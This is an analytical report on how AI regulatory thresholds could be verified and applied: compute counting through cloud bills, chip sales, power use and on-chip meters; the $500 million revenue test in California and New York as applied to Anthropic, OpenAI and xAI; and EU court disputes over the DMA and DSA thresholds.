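Suppliers' records can be incomplete. Heim and colleagues observe that some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with large cloud companies. They propose applying record-keeping duties to internal computing as well, so that a company couldn't avoid the duties by supplying itself. That would fill the gap in the records, but the evidence about the company would again come from the company itself. A cloud provider that has invested in its customer isn't fully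 independent either.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates collecting billing records as feasible for providers now. It also describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40 percent utilisation, a warning at half the threshold of 10^26 operations would come after about 35 million H100 hours. A customer that divides its work among providers might not reach that level with any of them, so someone would have to combine the providers' records.

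### Chip sales and electricity

Sales records can show whether a company had enough chips for a training run that it describes or denies. A developer needs about 32,500 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Few companies own that many, and sellers have records of each purchase.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. If each of those chips were as fast as an H100, together they could support about 100 training runs of that size at once.

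Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't reveal where it is or who uses it. A separate Epoch AI project, which looked only for large facilities, found the sites of 15 percent of the chips. Many owners are cloud companies, so a developer that rents all its chips might not appear in the sales records. Sales records are best for finding companies that officials should question, and the cloud companies' bills can then show who used the chips.

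Electricity use helps locate large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because their cooling equipment is visible. A 90-day run on 32,500 H100s would need about 33 megawatts. The 758 chips at the export threshold need less than 1 megawatt, and a site that small is hard to tell from an ordinary building.

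Electricity meter readings are less useful for settling a disputed total. At 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the 91 million chip-hours in the California example would use about 91 gigawatt-hours. Both sides could accept that reading and still disagree about the number of operations, because it doesn't establish the chips' utilisation. The reading would help if the developer had admitted to only 40 million chip-hours, because more than half the energy would then be unexplained.

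High power use does not necessarily mean that a developer is training AI, because climate models and simulations of molecules also use large amounts of power for long periods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power readings would lead someone to mistake such work for AI training. Until researchers measure that error rate, regulators can treat a high electricity bill as a reason to ask questions, but not as evidence that a developer crossed a threshold.

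Governments are beginning to collect some of this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Both figures for the same site are more useful than either alone, because low power use relative to the number of chips imported could show that many of them were idle or had gone elsewhere.

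### Monitoring on the chip

A meter inside each chip could count operations directly, removing the need to estimate utilisation. H100s already have counters for several quantities, including floating-point operations, memory use and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these counters as a cheap starting point for cooperative companies but weak evidence against an uncooperative one, because engineers designed them to find faults and the operator can access them through the chip's software.

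Two designs that would be more secure are still proposals. In one, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 of the circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. In the other, a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. That processor would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

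No working prototype of a secure meter exists. By one estimate cited in the same paper, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and it would take another four years to spread widely. If they began now, secure meters would be common between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, regulators will have to rely on other records in threshold disputes.

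Even a perfect meter wouldn't produce the legal total, because it would also count work that the EU lets providers leave out. Officials would need the developer's job records to remove that work and divide the count between models. But the meter would give them a total that those records had to match.

Chip makers oppose compulsory monitoring of this kind. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to a bill that would require security features to prevent illegal resale. It calls such mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible, and says that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips. The objection applies more strongly to secure compute meters, which are further from being ready, but not to asking developers to save readings from the counters they already have.

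### Confidentiality, cost and false suspicion

Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also build AI models, so a customer may have good reason not to want them to analyse its training runs. A government database of those runs would also be a target for spies. Heim and colleagues reply that a regulator needs to know only the type of work and the amount of compute, and that providers already hold most of the information needed to determine both. Requiring providers to keep these records and hand them over only on a lawful demand would reveal less than routine reporting, but would be less useful for finding developers nobody suspects.

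The cost of checking customers and keeping records depends on where the government sets the threshold. At $2 an hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year to rent, so the export rule can require checks on customers with fairly modest budgets. Holland & Knight expects a significant burden for companies throughout the chip and AI supply chain. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the same price. Few customers spend that much, so requiring cloud companies to keep records on customers near the American AI threshold should be much cheaper than the export checks.

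False suspicion is the hardest of the three problems to avoid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, half the jobs it flags could be flagged by mistake. If a provider checked 2,000 large jobs, 100 of which were AI training, and the software was wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction, it would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 95 others. Many of the correct flags would be for training runs far below any legal threshold. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are trying to disguise their work.

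A provider should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask the customer for an explanation. The export rule's presumption goes further, although a data centre may have an innocent reason for being unable to answer, such as a privacy law that prevents it from naming its customers. The presumption is easier to defend in the export rule because its immediate effect is to require the seller to get a licence. Using it as a basis for fining a developer would be much harsher.

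### A federal definition without a number

The federal government has also begun to identify advanced models without using compute. Under an executive order published in the Federal Register (2026) on 5 June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. The order does not define the term, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes. The order also sets up a voluntary channel for developers to work with the government before releasing such models.

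This approach can include a powerful model that took relatively little compute to train, and nobody has to count operations or examine a cloud bill. But a developer can't work out its own status from a classified test, officials can't decide until they have a model to test, and outsiders can't check the decision. Those drawbacks are tolerable while participation is voluntary. If Congress attached fines to the definition, a developer could argue strongly that it was entitled to know in advance whether the law covered its model.

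## Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI: applying a $500 million revenue threshold

California and New York impose heavier duties on a frontier developer only if it also meets a revenue test, which the two states word identically. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer meets the test if it "together with its affiliates" had "annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Neither act defines gross revenues or control, and neither limits the total to sales in the state or to sales of AI. A frontier developer that earned $60 million from a chatbot and $450 million from selling furniture in Europe would therefore meet the test.

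Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all have revenue well above $500 million, provided that X and SpaceX count towards xAI's total. Applying the test to them still shows which of its words could determine whether a smaller company meets the threshold. The examples below assume that each company has trained a frontier model.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is the easiest case because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. Such a filing must include audited annual accounts, and investors can sue the company and the people who sign it over false figures. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The 2025 figure makes Anthropic a large frontier developer throughout 2026, and it will remain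 one in 2027 because its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's audited revenue for 2025 became public nearly ten months into 2026, the year to which it applied. The delay did no harm in Anthropic's case, but it would be awkward for a company with about $500 million in revenue in 2026. That company would have to classify itself on 1 January 2027 from its own books, before its auditors had finished. If the auditors later reduced its revenue from $505 million to $495 million, the company could argue that it had never been large, because the test concerns the revenue it "had", not the figure it first recorded.

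Some companies' financial years don't match the calendar. Suppose a developer's year ends in June, and its quarterly revenue grows like this:

| Quarter | Revenue |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $90 million |
| October to December 2025 | $110 million |
| January to March 2026 | $130 million |
| April to June 2026 | $150 million |
| July to September 2026 | $170 million |
| October to December 2026 | $190 million |

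The developer's audited accounts show revenue of $480 million for the year to June 2026, which is below the $500 million threshold. Its revenue for calendar 2026 was $640 million, so it is a large frontier developer in 2027. To prove this, the state would have to add up quarterly figures that auditors may not have checked.

### Run rate and calendar-year revenue

News reports about AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, also called a run rate. Mint's *OpenAI's revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* explains that companies usually calculate it by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. For a fast-growing company, the result is much higher than its revenue for the year just ended.

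According to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*, Anthropic's run rate was nearly $1 billion in December 2024, which implies about $83 million in sales that month. Its revenue for the whole year was $386 million, below the $500 million threshold. If SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic would therefore have had only the lighter duties throughout 2025, even though it took in more than nine times the threshold that year.

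The $100 million threshold in the version of the bill that BSA criticised in August 2025 would have covered Anthropic that year.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 differ just as clearly, although both are far above the threshold. Fortune (2026), citing a statement by the company's finance chief, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue topped $20 billion that year. Its audited revenue was $13.07 billion.

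A run rate can also understate the annual revenue that determines a company's duties. If a developer takes in $60 million a month from January to September and $30 million a month from October to December, its December run rate is $360 million, but its revenue for the year is $630 million. It therefore has the heavier duties for all of the following year, even if its sales stay low.

Using the previous year's revenue is practical because a developer knows its status by early January and keeps it until December. For companies that grow as fast as Anthropic, legislators could shorten the delay by using revenue from the last four quarters instead of the last calendar year.

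### Counting sales through cloud companies

Many customers buy access to AI models through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the model's developer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The developer can record the customer's full payment as revenue and the fee as an expense, which is called gross accounting. In net accounting, it records only the amount it receives as revenue.

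Anthropic's filing uses the gross method (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, First Read*, 2026). In 2025 its sales through cloud companies came to about $2.16 billion, on which it paid about $351 million in fees (Reuters, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). Subtracting the fees would reduce its total revenue by 7.6 percent, from $4.59 billion to $4.24 billion. That is within the 6 to 10 percent range that a person familiar with the company's finances estimated (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

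OpenAI counts less of its sales as revenue than Anthropic does. Reuters' *OpenAI's annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* cites a Financial Times report of 8 October that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, compared with the $70 billion reported earlier. The higher figure included sales through cloud companies in an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's.

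Reports differ on how OpenAI counts revenue from sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), OpenAI leaves this revenue out, whereas Axios reports that it includes its own share of certain partner sales. Fees like Anthropic's, at 16 percent, can't explain the $20 billion gap, because they would require $125 billion in partner sales, far more than the $70 billion total. Either OpenAI's partners keep a much larger share, or OpenAI leaves some of these sales out altogether.

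### $600 million gross or $400 million net

The choice between gross and net accounting could decide whether a smaller developer meets the $500 million threshold. Suppose customers pay $600 million in a year for a company's models, all through cloud companies that keep $200 million of it. The developer's revenue is $600 million by the gross method and $400 million by the net method.

The word "gross" supports the $600 million figure, since it ordinarily means revenue before expenses, and a sales commission is an expense. California courts must also construe SB 53 liberally. But the revenue has to be the developer's own. If the cloud company buys access to the model wholesale and resells it under its own contracts, the developer earns only the wholesale price, and the other $200 million is the cloud company's revenue, even when revenue is measured gross.

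A court would therefore do better to ask who sold the service. US accounting rules contain a similar test. A company is the principal in a sale, and records the full price, if it controls the service before the customer receives it. The factors are who is responsible for delivering the service, who sets the price and who bears the loss if it doesn't sell. The right figure is $600 million if the developer does these things and $400 million if the cloud company does. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidance on merger control, a tour operator counts the full price of a package holiday, while a travel agent counts only its commission.

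A developer's audited accounts would be a good starting point, but they shouldn't be conclusive. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can legitimately reach different conclusions. If a court accepted each company's choice, two developers with identical sales could have different duties. The developer's contracts with the cloud companies and its correspondence with the SEC would be better evidence. SEC staff may ask a company to clarify its accounting policies before its shares go on sale, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

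Few companies will be close enough to the threshold for this to matter. If a developer paid the same share of its revenue in fees as Anthropic did in 2025, the two methods would give different results only if its gross revenue was between $500 million and about $541 million. The range widens as cloud companies sell more of a developer's output or keep more of the price. To lighten its paperwork, a developer could also change its contracts to make the cloud company the seller, but it would lose control over prices and its direct relationship with customers.

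### Whether Amazon controls Anthropic

Both acts define affiliates by control, in almost the same words as federal securities rules. Those rules also define control itself, as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, contracts or other means. California's Corporations Code has a similar definition. A court would probably borrow one of these definitions.

Under that definition, a large investment doesn't by itself make two companies affiliates. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9 percent in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Amazon and Google are due to hold Class N shares, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Anthropic describes that class as having almost no voting rights. Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and sells its models, but this is weak evidence of control by contract because Anthropic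 also buys from and sells through Amazon's competitors.

Whether an investor's revenue counts toward the threshold makes no difference for Anthropic in 2026, but it would determine whether a laboratory with $30 million in revenue and one dominant investor is covered. The investor's revenue would count if it could choose most of the directors, but probably not if it could only block a sale of the company. The power to veto the annual budget or dismiss the chief executive falls between these two cases, and neither act gives a court any guidance on such rights.

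An independent trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, while the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters once the share sale is complete, so which of them controls the company depends on whether control is measured by board elections or by shareholder votes. New York's act makes it easier to treat the founders as a single controller, because it defines a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert. California's SB 53 doesn't define the word. If the founders jointly owned another business, its revenue could therefore count toward the threshold in New York, but its inclusion could be disputed in California.

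### xAI before and after SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, merged with his social network, X, in March 2025 and became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes SpaceX as xAI's owner. Because SpaceX controls xAI, SpaceX's revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet counts towards the $500 million.

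SpaceX may have been an affiliate even before the deal. Filings with the Federal Communications Commission have long shown Musk with a majority of SpaceX's votes. If he also controlled xAI, the two companies were already under common control, and the deal did not change their status as affiliates. xAI was private, so the state would have needed its shareholder agreements to prove that he controlled it. SpaceX's later accounts could also help show this, because US accounting rules treat a merger of two companies under common control as if they had been combined all along. If SpaceX restated its earlier results to include xAI, that would be strong evidence that Musk had controlled both.

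The acts also don't set a date for deciding who a developer's affiliates are. In March 2026, the relevant revenue was from 2025, when SpaceX didn't yet own xAI. One could count last year's revenue from all of the developer's current affiliates, or only from companies that were affiliates last year. The first reading fits the wording better, since the acts refer to a developer that "together with its affiliates" had the revenue.

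| Period | Revenue year | Companies that count | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 until the merger | 2025 | xAI and X | Did Musk's control of both companies make SpaceX an affiliate? |
| From the merger to December 2026 | 2025 | xAI, X and, on the better reading, SpaceX | Does SpaceX's revenue from before the merger count? |
| 2027 | 2026 | The whole SpaceX group | None likely to matter |

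X's revenue alone probably puts xAI over the threshold for all three periods, since press reports put that revenue above $2 billion a year. The date would matter more if, in June 2026, a company with $3 billion in revenue bought a start-up with $50 million. On the first reading, the start-up would become a large frontier developer on the day of the sale, while on the second it would not become one until January 2027.

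Control is harder to establish at Tesla, where Musk holds a minority of the shares. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), a Delaware judge found that he controlled the company with about 22 percent of the votes, at least when it set his pay. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in 2025 without settling whether he had control. xAI counts as large without Tesla's revenue, but a small laboratory whose founder also runs a big listed company could face the argument that the company's revenue counts toward the laboratory's total.

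### Sales within a group

Companies in the same group often sell to one another, so adding up their separate revenues would count some of the money twice. Suppose a laboratory earns $150 million from outside customers and $200 million from its parent, and the parent earns $300 million from outside customers. Their separate revenues add up to $650 million, but consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one business, leave out the internal sale and show $450 million.

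Neither act addresses whether sales between companies in the same group count. The word "collectively" suggests looking at the group as a whole, which favours $450 million. That is also the more sensible answer, because otherwise a group could cross the threshold just by increasing sales between its own companies. Such sales can be large. Google DeepMind's British company has reported revenue of more than £1 billion a year, nearly all of it from other Alphabet companies, although Alphabet's outside sales alone put the group far above $500 million.

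Payments between unrelated AI companies count toward the threshold. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once the full capacity is delivered, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At that rate, five days of payments would put SpaceX's group over the threshold. The payments reduce Anthropic's profit but not its gross revenue.

### Large computing budgets and little revenue

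Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It announced at its launch that it wouldn't release a product until it had built a safe superintelligence. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $3 billion would pay for about 20 training runs of 10^26 operations. The company hasn't published its training compute. Even if it has trained a frontier model, it has only the lighter duties unless it or its affiliates have more than $500 million in revenue. Alphabet and Nvidia have invested in the company, but their revenue doesn't count unless one of them controls it. New York's proposed spending test is meant to cover companies like this.

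Such a company's only substantial income might be interest on its investors' money. At 4 percent, $3 billion earns $120 million a year, and a laboratory would need $12.5 billion in the bank to earn $500 million. Accountants normally list interest separately from an AI company's revenue, but California's tax law includes it in "gross receipts". Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. At 4 percent, that would earn about $5.3 billion a year, more than its sales in 2025. A court would probably exclude interest, because legislators seem to have chosen revenue to measure a developer's commercial size, but the state could reasonably argue that interest counts.

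### Evidence for private and foreign companies

Most private companies in the United States don't have to publish accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 is public only because of a leak to the writer Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified. Private companies usually still have accounts, because investors and lenders ask for them, and the state can subpoena those accounts.

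The state can also get evidence from the cloud companies, app stores and payment processors that handle a developer's sales, since they have records of what customers paid through them. Amazon and Google collected the payments for 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, so their records could independently confirm that share of its revenue. Those sales alone were more than four times the $500 million threshold, so the state wouldn't need to prove Anthropic's full revenue. Proving that a company was below the threshold is harder, because it requires a complete account of its sales and those of its affiliates.

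The evidence of a foreign company's revenue depends on where it is based and whether it sells shares to the public. Large private companies in Britain must file audited accounts, which are public. Most private companies in China don't publish theirs, and an American subpoena is hard to enforce there. Payment records held in the United States would show only part of such a company's sales, though for a popular service that might be enough to show that revenue exceeds $500 million.

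Exchange rates can also affect whether a developer meets the threshold. A European developer with €450 million in revenue has $486 million at $1.08 to the euro and $517.5 million at $1.15. Neither state specifies which rate to use. South Korea's decree uses the average rate for the year, which is a sensible model.

### What merger and privacy law already settle

Other laws that depend on a company's size have had to answer many of these questions.

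| | AI acts in California and New York | US merger filings | EU merger control | California privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Annual gross revenues | Annual net sales | Turnover from ordinary activities, after rebates and sales taxes | Annual gross revenues |
| Period | Preceding calendar year | Last regularly prepared annual statement | Last audited financial year, adjusted for later purchases and sales of businesses | Preceding calendar year |
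| Control | Not defined | Half the votes, or the power to name half the directors | Most of the capital, votes or board seats, or the right to manage | More than half the votes, most board seats or a controlling influence |
| Sales within the group | Not addressed | Not counted twice | Excluded | Not addressed |

In the United States, companies planning some mergers must notify the government only if their sales or assets are large enough. Under federal rules, the annual sales figure comes from the last statement the company prepared in the ordinary course of business, which must be no more than 15 months old. This figure may be slightly out of date, but it is hard to dispute, and a company can't prepare special accounts to get under the threshold.

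The EU puts more weight on current circumstances. The European Commission starts from audited accounts, then adds the turnover of businesses the company has since bought and subtracts that of businesses it has sold. This method would settle the question about xAI, because SpaceX's 2025 revenue would count as soon as the merger took effect. It requires more work than the American method, and the parties can dispute each adjustment.

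California's privacy law is the closest match in wording. It covers businesses whose annual gross revenues in the preceding calendar year exceeded a set amount, originally $25 million and now $26.625 million after an inflation adjustment. It also defines control, and a court interpreting SB 53 might borrow that definition. But it doesn't define "gross revenues", so it wouldn't help a court decide between $600 million and $400 million.

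A short definition in the AI acts could settle most of these points. It could take revenue from the developer's consolidated accounts, exclude interest and sales within the group, set an exchange rate, and count current affiliates' revenue for the whole preceding year. For sales through cloud companies, it could require every developer to count the price the final customer paid. That rule would sometimes include money the developer never received, but it would treat companies with identical sales alike.

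New York's regulator could probably adopt such a definition by rule, but California would need a new law. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covers. Instead, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, including that of a large frontier developer. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

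## ByteDance, Zalando and ChatGPT: disputed thresholds before the European Commission and courts

No EU court appears to have ruled yet on the AI Act's compute threshold, but EU courts have heard several disputes under two earlier laws that also rely on numbers companies report. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, treat competitors and customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates companies under both laws. A company that objects can sue in the General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice.

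Crossing the DMA's thresholds creates a presumption, as in the AI Act, so a company can accept the figures and contest the presumption. Under the DSA, however, a platform with 45 million users is very large by definition, so the company can only dispute the count or argue that it isn't the kind of service the law covers.

### ByteDance and the standard for rebuttal

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, notified the Commission in July 2023 that TikTok might make it a gatekeeper. The law presumes each of a gatekeeper's three features from a numerical test. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) gives the tests and ByteDance's results, with some figures withheld:

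| What the law presumes | Threshold | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the service available in at least three member states | Turnover below, market value above, TikTok available in every member state |
| An important gateway between businesses and users | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year | 125 million users and more than 10,000 business users |
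| An entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years | Met in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

ByteDance was the only gatekeeper below the turnover threshold, according to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*.

In its notification, ByteDance denied meeting the third test. Whether it met the test could depend on which businesses counted as users. Some had registered formally with TikTok, giving contact details and a licence number, while many others had only marked their accounts as business accounts. Both counts were above 10,000 in 2022, but there were no registered businesses in 2020 or 2021 because TikTok introduced registration only in 2022, and only in some countries. The Commission counted the self-marked accounts and found more than 10,000 in all three years. By the time the case reached court, ByteDance no longer disputed the method or any of the thresholds.

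The case was therefore about rebutting the DMA's presumptions. The DMA lets a company present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is, exceptionally, not a gatekeeper despite its size. If these don't "manifestly" call the presumptions into question, the Commission can reject them at once. If they do, it can open a longer inquiry called a market investigation. ByteDance argued that evidence raising doubts should be enough for an investigation, but the General Court held that a company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question.

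That standard is demanding, but it doesn't require conclusive proof. At one point in its decision, the Commission had asked ByteDance for "convincing" evidence. The court said that requiring evidence to settle the matter conclusively would go beyond the law, but it concluded from the rest of the decision that the Commission hadn't done so. The court also accepted that evidence needn't be numerical, provided it relates directly to one of the presumptions.

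### Why ByteDance's evidence fell short

ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China and was weak evidence of its power in Europe, where TikTok earned less than 5 percent of the group's revenue. The court replied that a company can spend money it made in China on growing in Europe. ByteDance had to prove any claim that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, and TikTok's rapid growth in Europe suggested they did not.

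ByteDance also argued that users weren't tied to TikTok. It submitted figures showing that 82 percent of TikTok's users also used Instagram, while only 48 percent of Instagram's users also used TikTok. Much of that difference arises because Instagram has more users. Eighty-two percent of TikTok's 125 million users is about 103 million people, who make up a smaller share of Instagram's audience. The court also noted that, for every network in ByteDance's data, more than 65 percent of users used two others. If using several networks were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network could be a gateway.

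The figures also didn't measure how much people used each network. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok and opens Facebook once a month counts as a user of both. ByteDance had given the Commission no evidence on intensity of use, although the Commission had found that people, especially the young, spent more time on TikTok than on other networks.

ByteDance also said it lacked an ecosystem, meaning a group of connected services that makes it harder for users to leave, but it offered little support for this. The court accepted that a company rebutting a presumption can't be required to take "excessive or unrealistic steps". But ByteDance could easily have listed its European services and explained how they were connected, and as their provider it was in the best position to do so.

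ByteDance told the court that TikTok had only 5 to 10 percent of the combined users of nine large platforms, a comparison it had never given the Commission. The court refused to consider it because, under the DMA, companies are to present their arguments with their notification and the Commission has little time to decide. The Commission designated ByteDance 64 days after the company's notification. ByteDance had one week during that period to reply to the Commission's preliminary views, although the two sides had met at least four times before the notification.

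The Commission wrongly dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover and its advertising figures as irrelevant, and it never gave ByteDance a chance to respond to its finding that the company had an ecosystem. The court found that the first two errors couldn't have affected the outcome, and that the Commission's other reasons would have justified the designation even if ByteDance had no ecosystem. A company challenging a designation therefore has to show that the Commission made an error and that the error could have affected the outcome.

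### Successful rebuttals and the appeal

Other companies have rebutted the same presumptions. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, and decided after market investigations not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services. Microsoft's data showed that Bing had 3.6 percent of search engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. TikTok, by contrast, was already about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram. A company that crosses a threshold but is far behind the leader evidently has a much better case than one that is catching up.

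ByteDance appealed in September 2024, arguing among other grounds that the General Court had made the presumptions impossible to rebut in practice by relying so heavily on TikTok's large and growing user numbers (*Appeal brought on 26 September 2024 by Bytedance Ltd*, EUR-Lex, 2024). This claim has some merit, because the court repeatedly answered arguments about what the numbers meant by pointing to how large they were. But the court also identified evidence that could have helped, such as data on intensity of use, and Microsoft and Apple have shown that rebuttal is possible.

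At the hearing in May 2026, ByteDance's lawyer said 70 to 80 percent of TikTok's users also used several other platforms. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups might still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). ByteDance also argued that a company should only have to present evidence relevant to the presumption to get a market investigation, where it could make its full case. Wolters Kluwer's commentator finds it reasonable that a company can't foresee, in a single filing, how much evidence it will need, but doubts that ByteDance's reading would lower the standard much.

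Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended on 15 October that it dismiss the appeal. The judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. They don't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026, so the "high degree of plausibility" standard could still change.

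### Zalando and the users it couldn't separate

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed the count of its users. Its website sells both its own stock and, through its Partner Programme, products from other sellers. The DSA's rules for online platforms cover only the Partner Programme sales, because in those Zalando publishes information that someone else supplied.

More than 83 million people used Zalando's site each month. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, a figure it based on the value of the Partner Programme's sales. The Commission counted every user and designated the site in April 2023. The General Court upheld the designation in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

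The court agreed with Zalando that its own sales fell outside the definition of a platform, so only people who had seen information from partner sellers counted toward the threshold. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, they shared one page with the same pictures and description, and the customer learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Because Zalando couldn't say how many of its 83 million users had seen partner information, the court held that the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it.

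Zalando's figure of 30 million was a poor substitute because the DSA counts people who view a product as well as those who buy it. Thirty million is about 36 percent of 83 million. If partners supplied that share of the products on the site and each visitor looked at two chosen at random, about 59 percent of visitors would have seen at least one partner product. That is 49 million people, which is above the threshold. If each visitor looked at ten products, almost 99 percent would have seen a partner product.

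To stay under the threshold of 45 million users, Zalando needed to show that no more than about 54 percent of its users had seen partner information. Only Zalando could have collected that evidence, because it designed the pages and ran the servers. The court's rule is therefore fair as well as convenient. If missing records had counted in Zalando's favour, every platform near the threshold would have had a reason not to keep them.

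Zalando said it would appeal and complained that the lack of a common counting method makes the law uncertain and uneven, Euronews (2025) reported. The General Court had already rejected its argument that the rules were too uncertain to be lawful. The complaint is still a reasonable criticism of the policy, because the DSA allows the Commission to set a counting method, and without one, two similar shops could publish figures that aren't comparable. But a common method wouldn't have helped Zalando unless it had let the company estimate viewers from sales.

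### Meta and TikTok: the right method in the wrong kind of document

A week after the Zalando ruling, the same court, the General Court of the European Union, ruled against the Commission in two cases about counting users. The DSA makes very large platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. In November 2023 the Commission set TikTok's fee in an implementing decision, which applies a law to a particular case. TikTok asked the court to annul that decision in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), and Meta brought a parallel case over the fees for Facebook and Instagram.

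Each platform's fee depends partly on its number of users, so one company's count can change what another pays. If two platforms with 100 million and 150 million users share a €10 million cost in proportion to their users, they pay €4 million and €6 million. If the first persuades the Commission that it has only 75 million, its share falls to €3.3 million and the second pays €6.7 million. The DSA also caps each fee at a share of the company's profits, which this example leaves out.

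The Commission had used a common method to count every platform's users but set it out in the individual fee decisions. The court held that the method was an essential part of determining the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission makes under powers granted by the legislature. The European Parliament and the member states can block a delegated act before it takes effect, but they cannot block an individual decision such as the one addressed to TikTok.

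The court therefore annulled the decisions without finding that the Commission had miscounted users. It kept them in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. Meta and TikTok won an important point about who makes the rules, but the judgments did not mean they had overpaid.

The Zalando and fee rulings can be reconciled. In Zalando's case, the Commission applied the DSA's definition to figures about one company's users, and the law didn't make a common method a condition of designation. For the fees, the DSA required the Commission to set out the detailed method in a delegated act, but the Commission had put an essential part of it outside that act.

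### ChatGPT's search users

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT's search function, as the DSA requires. The search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in that class (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

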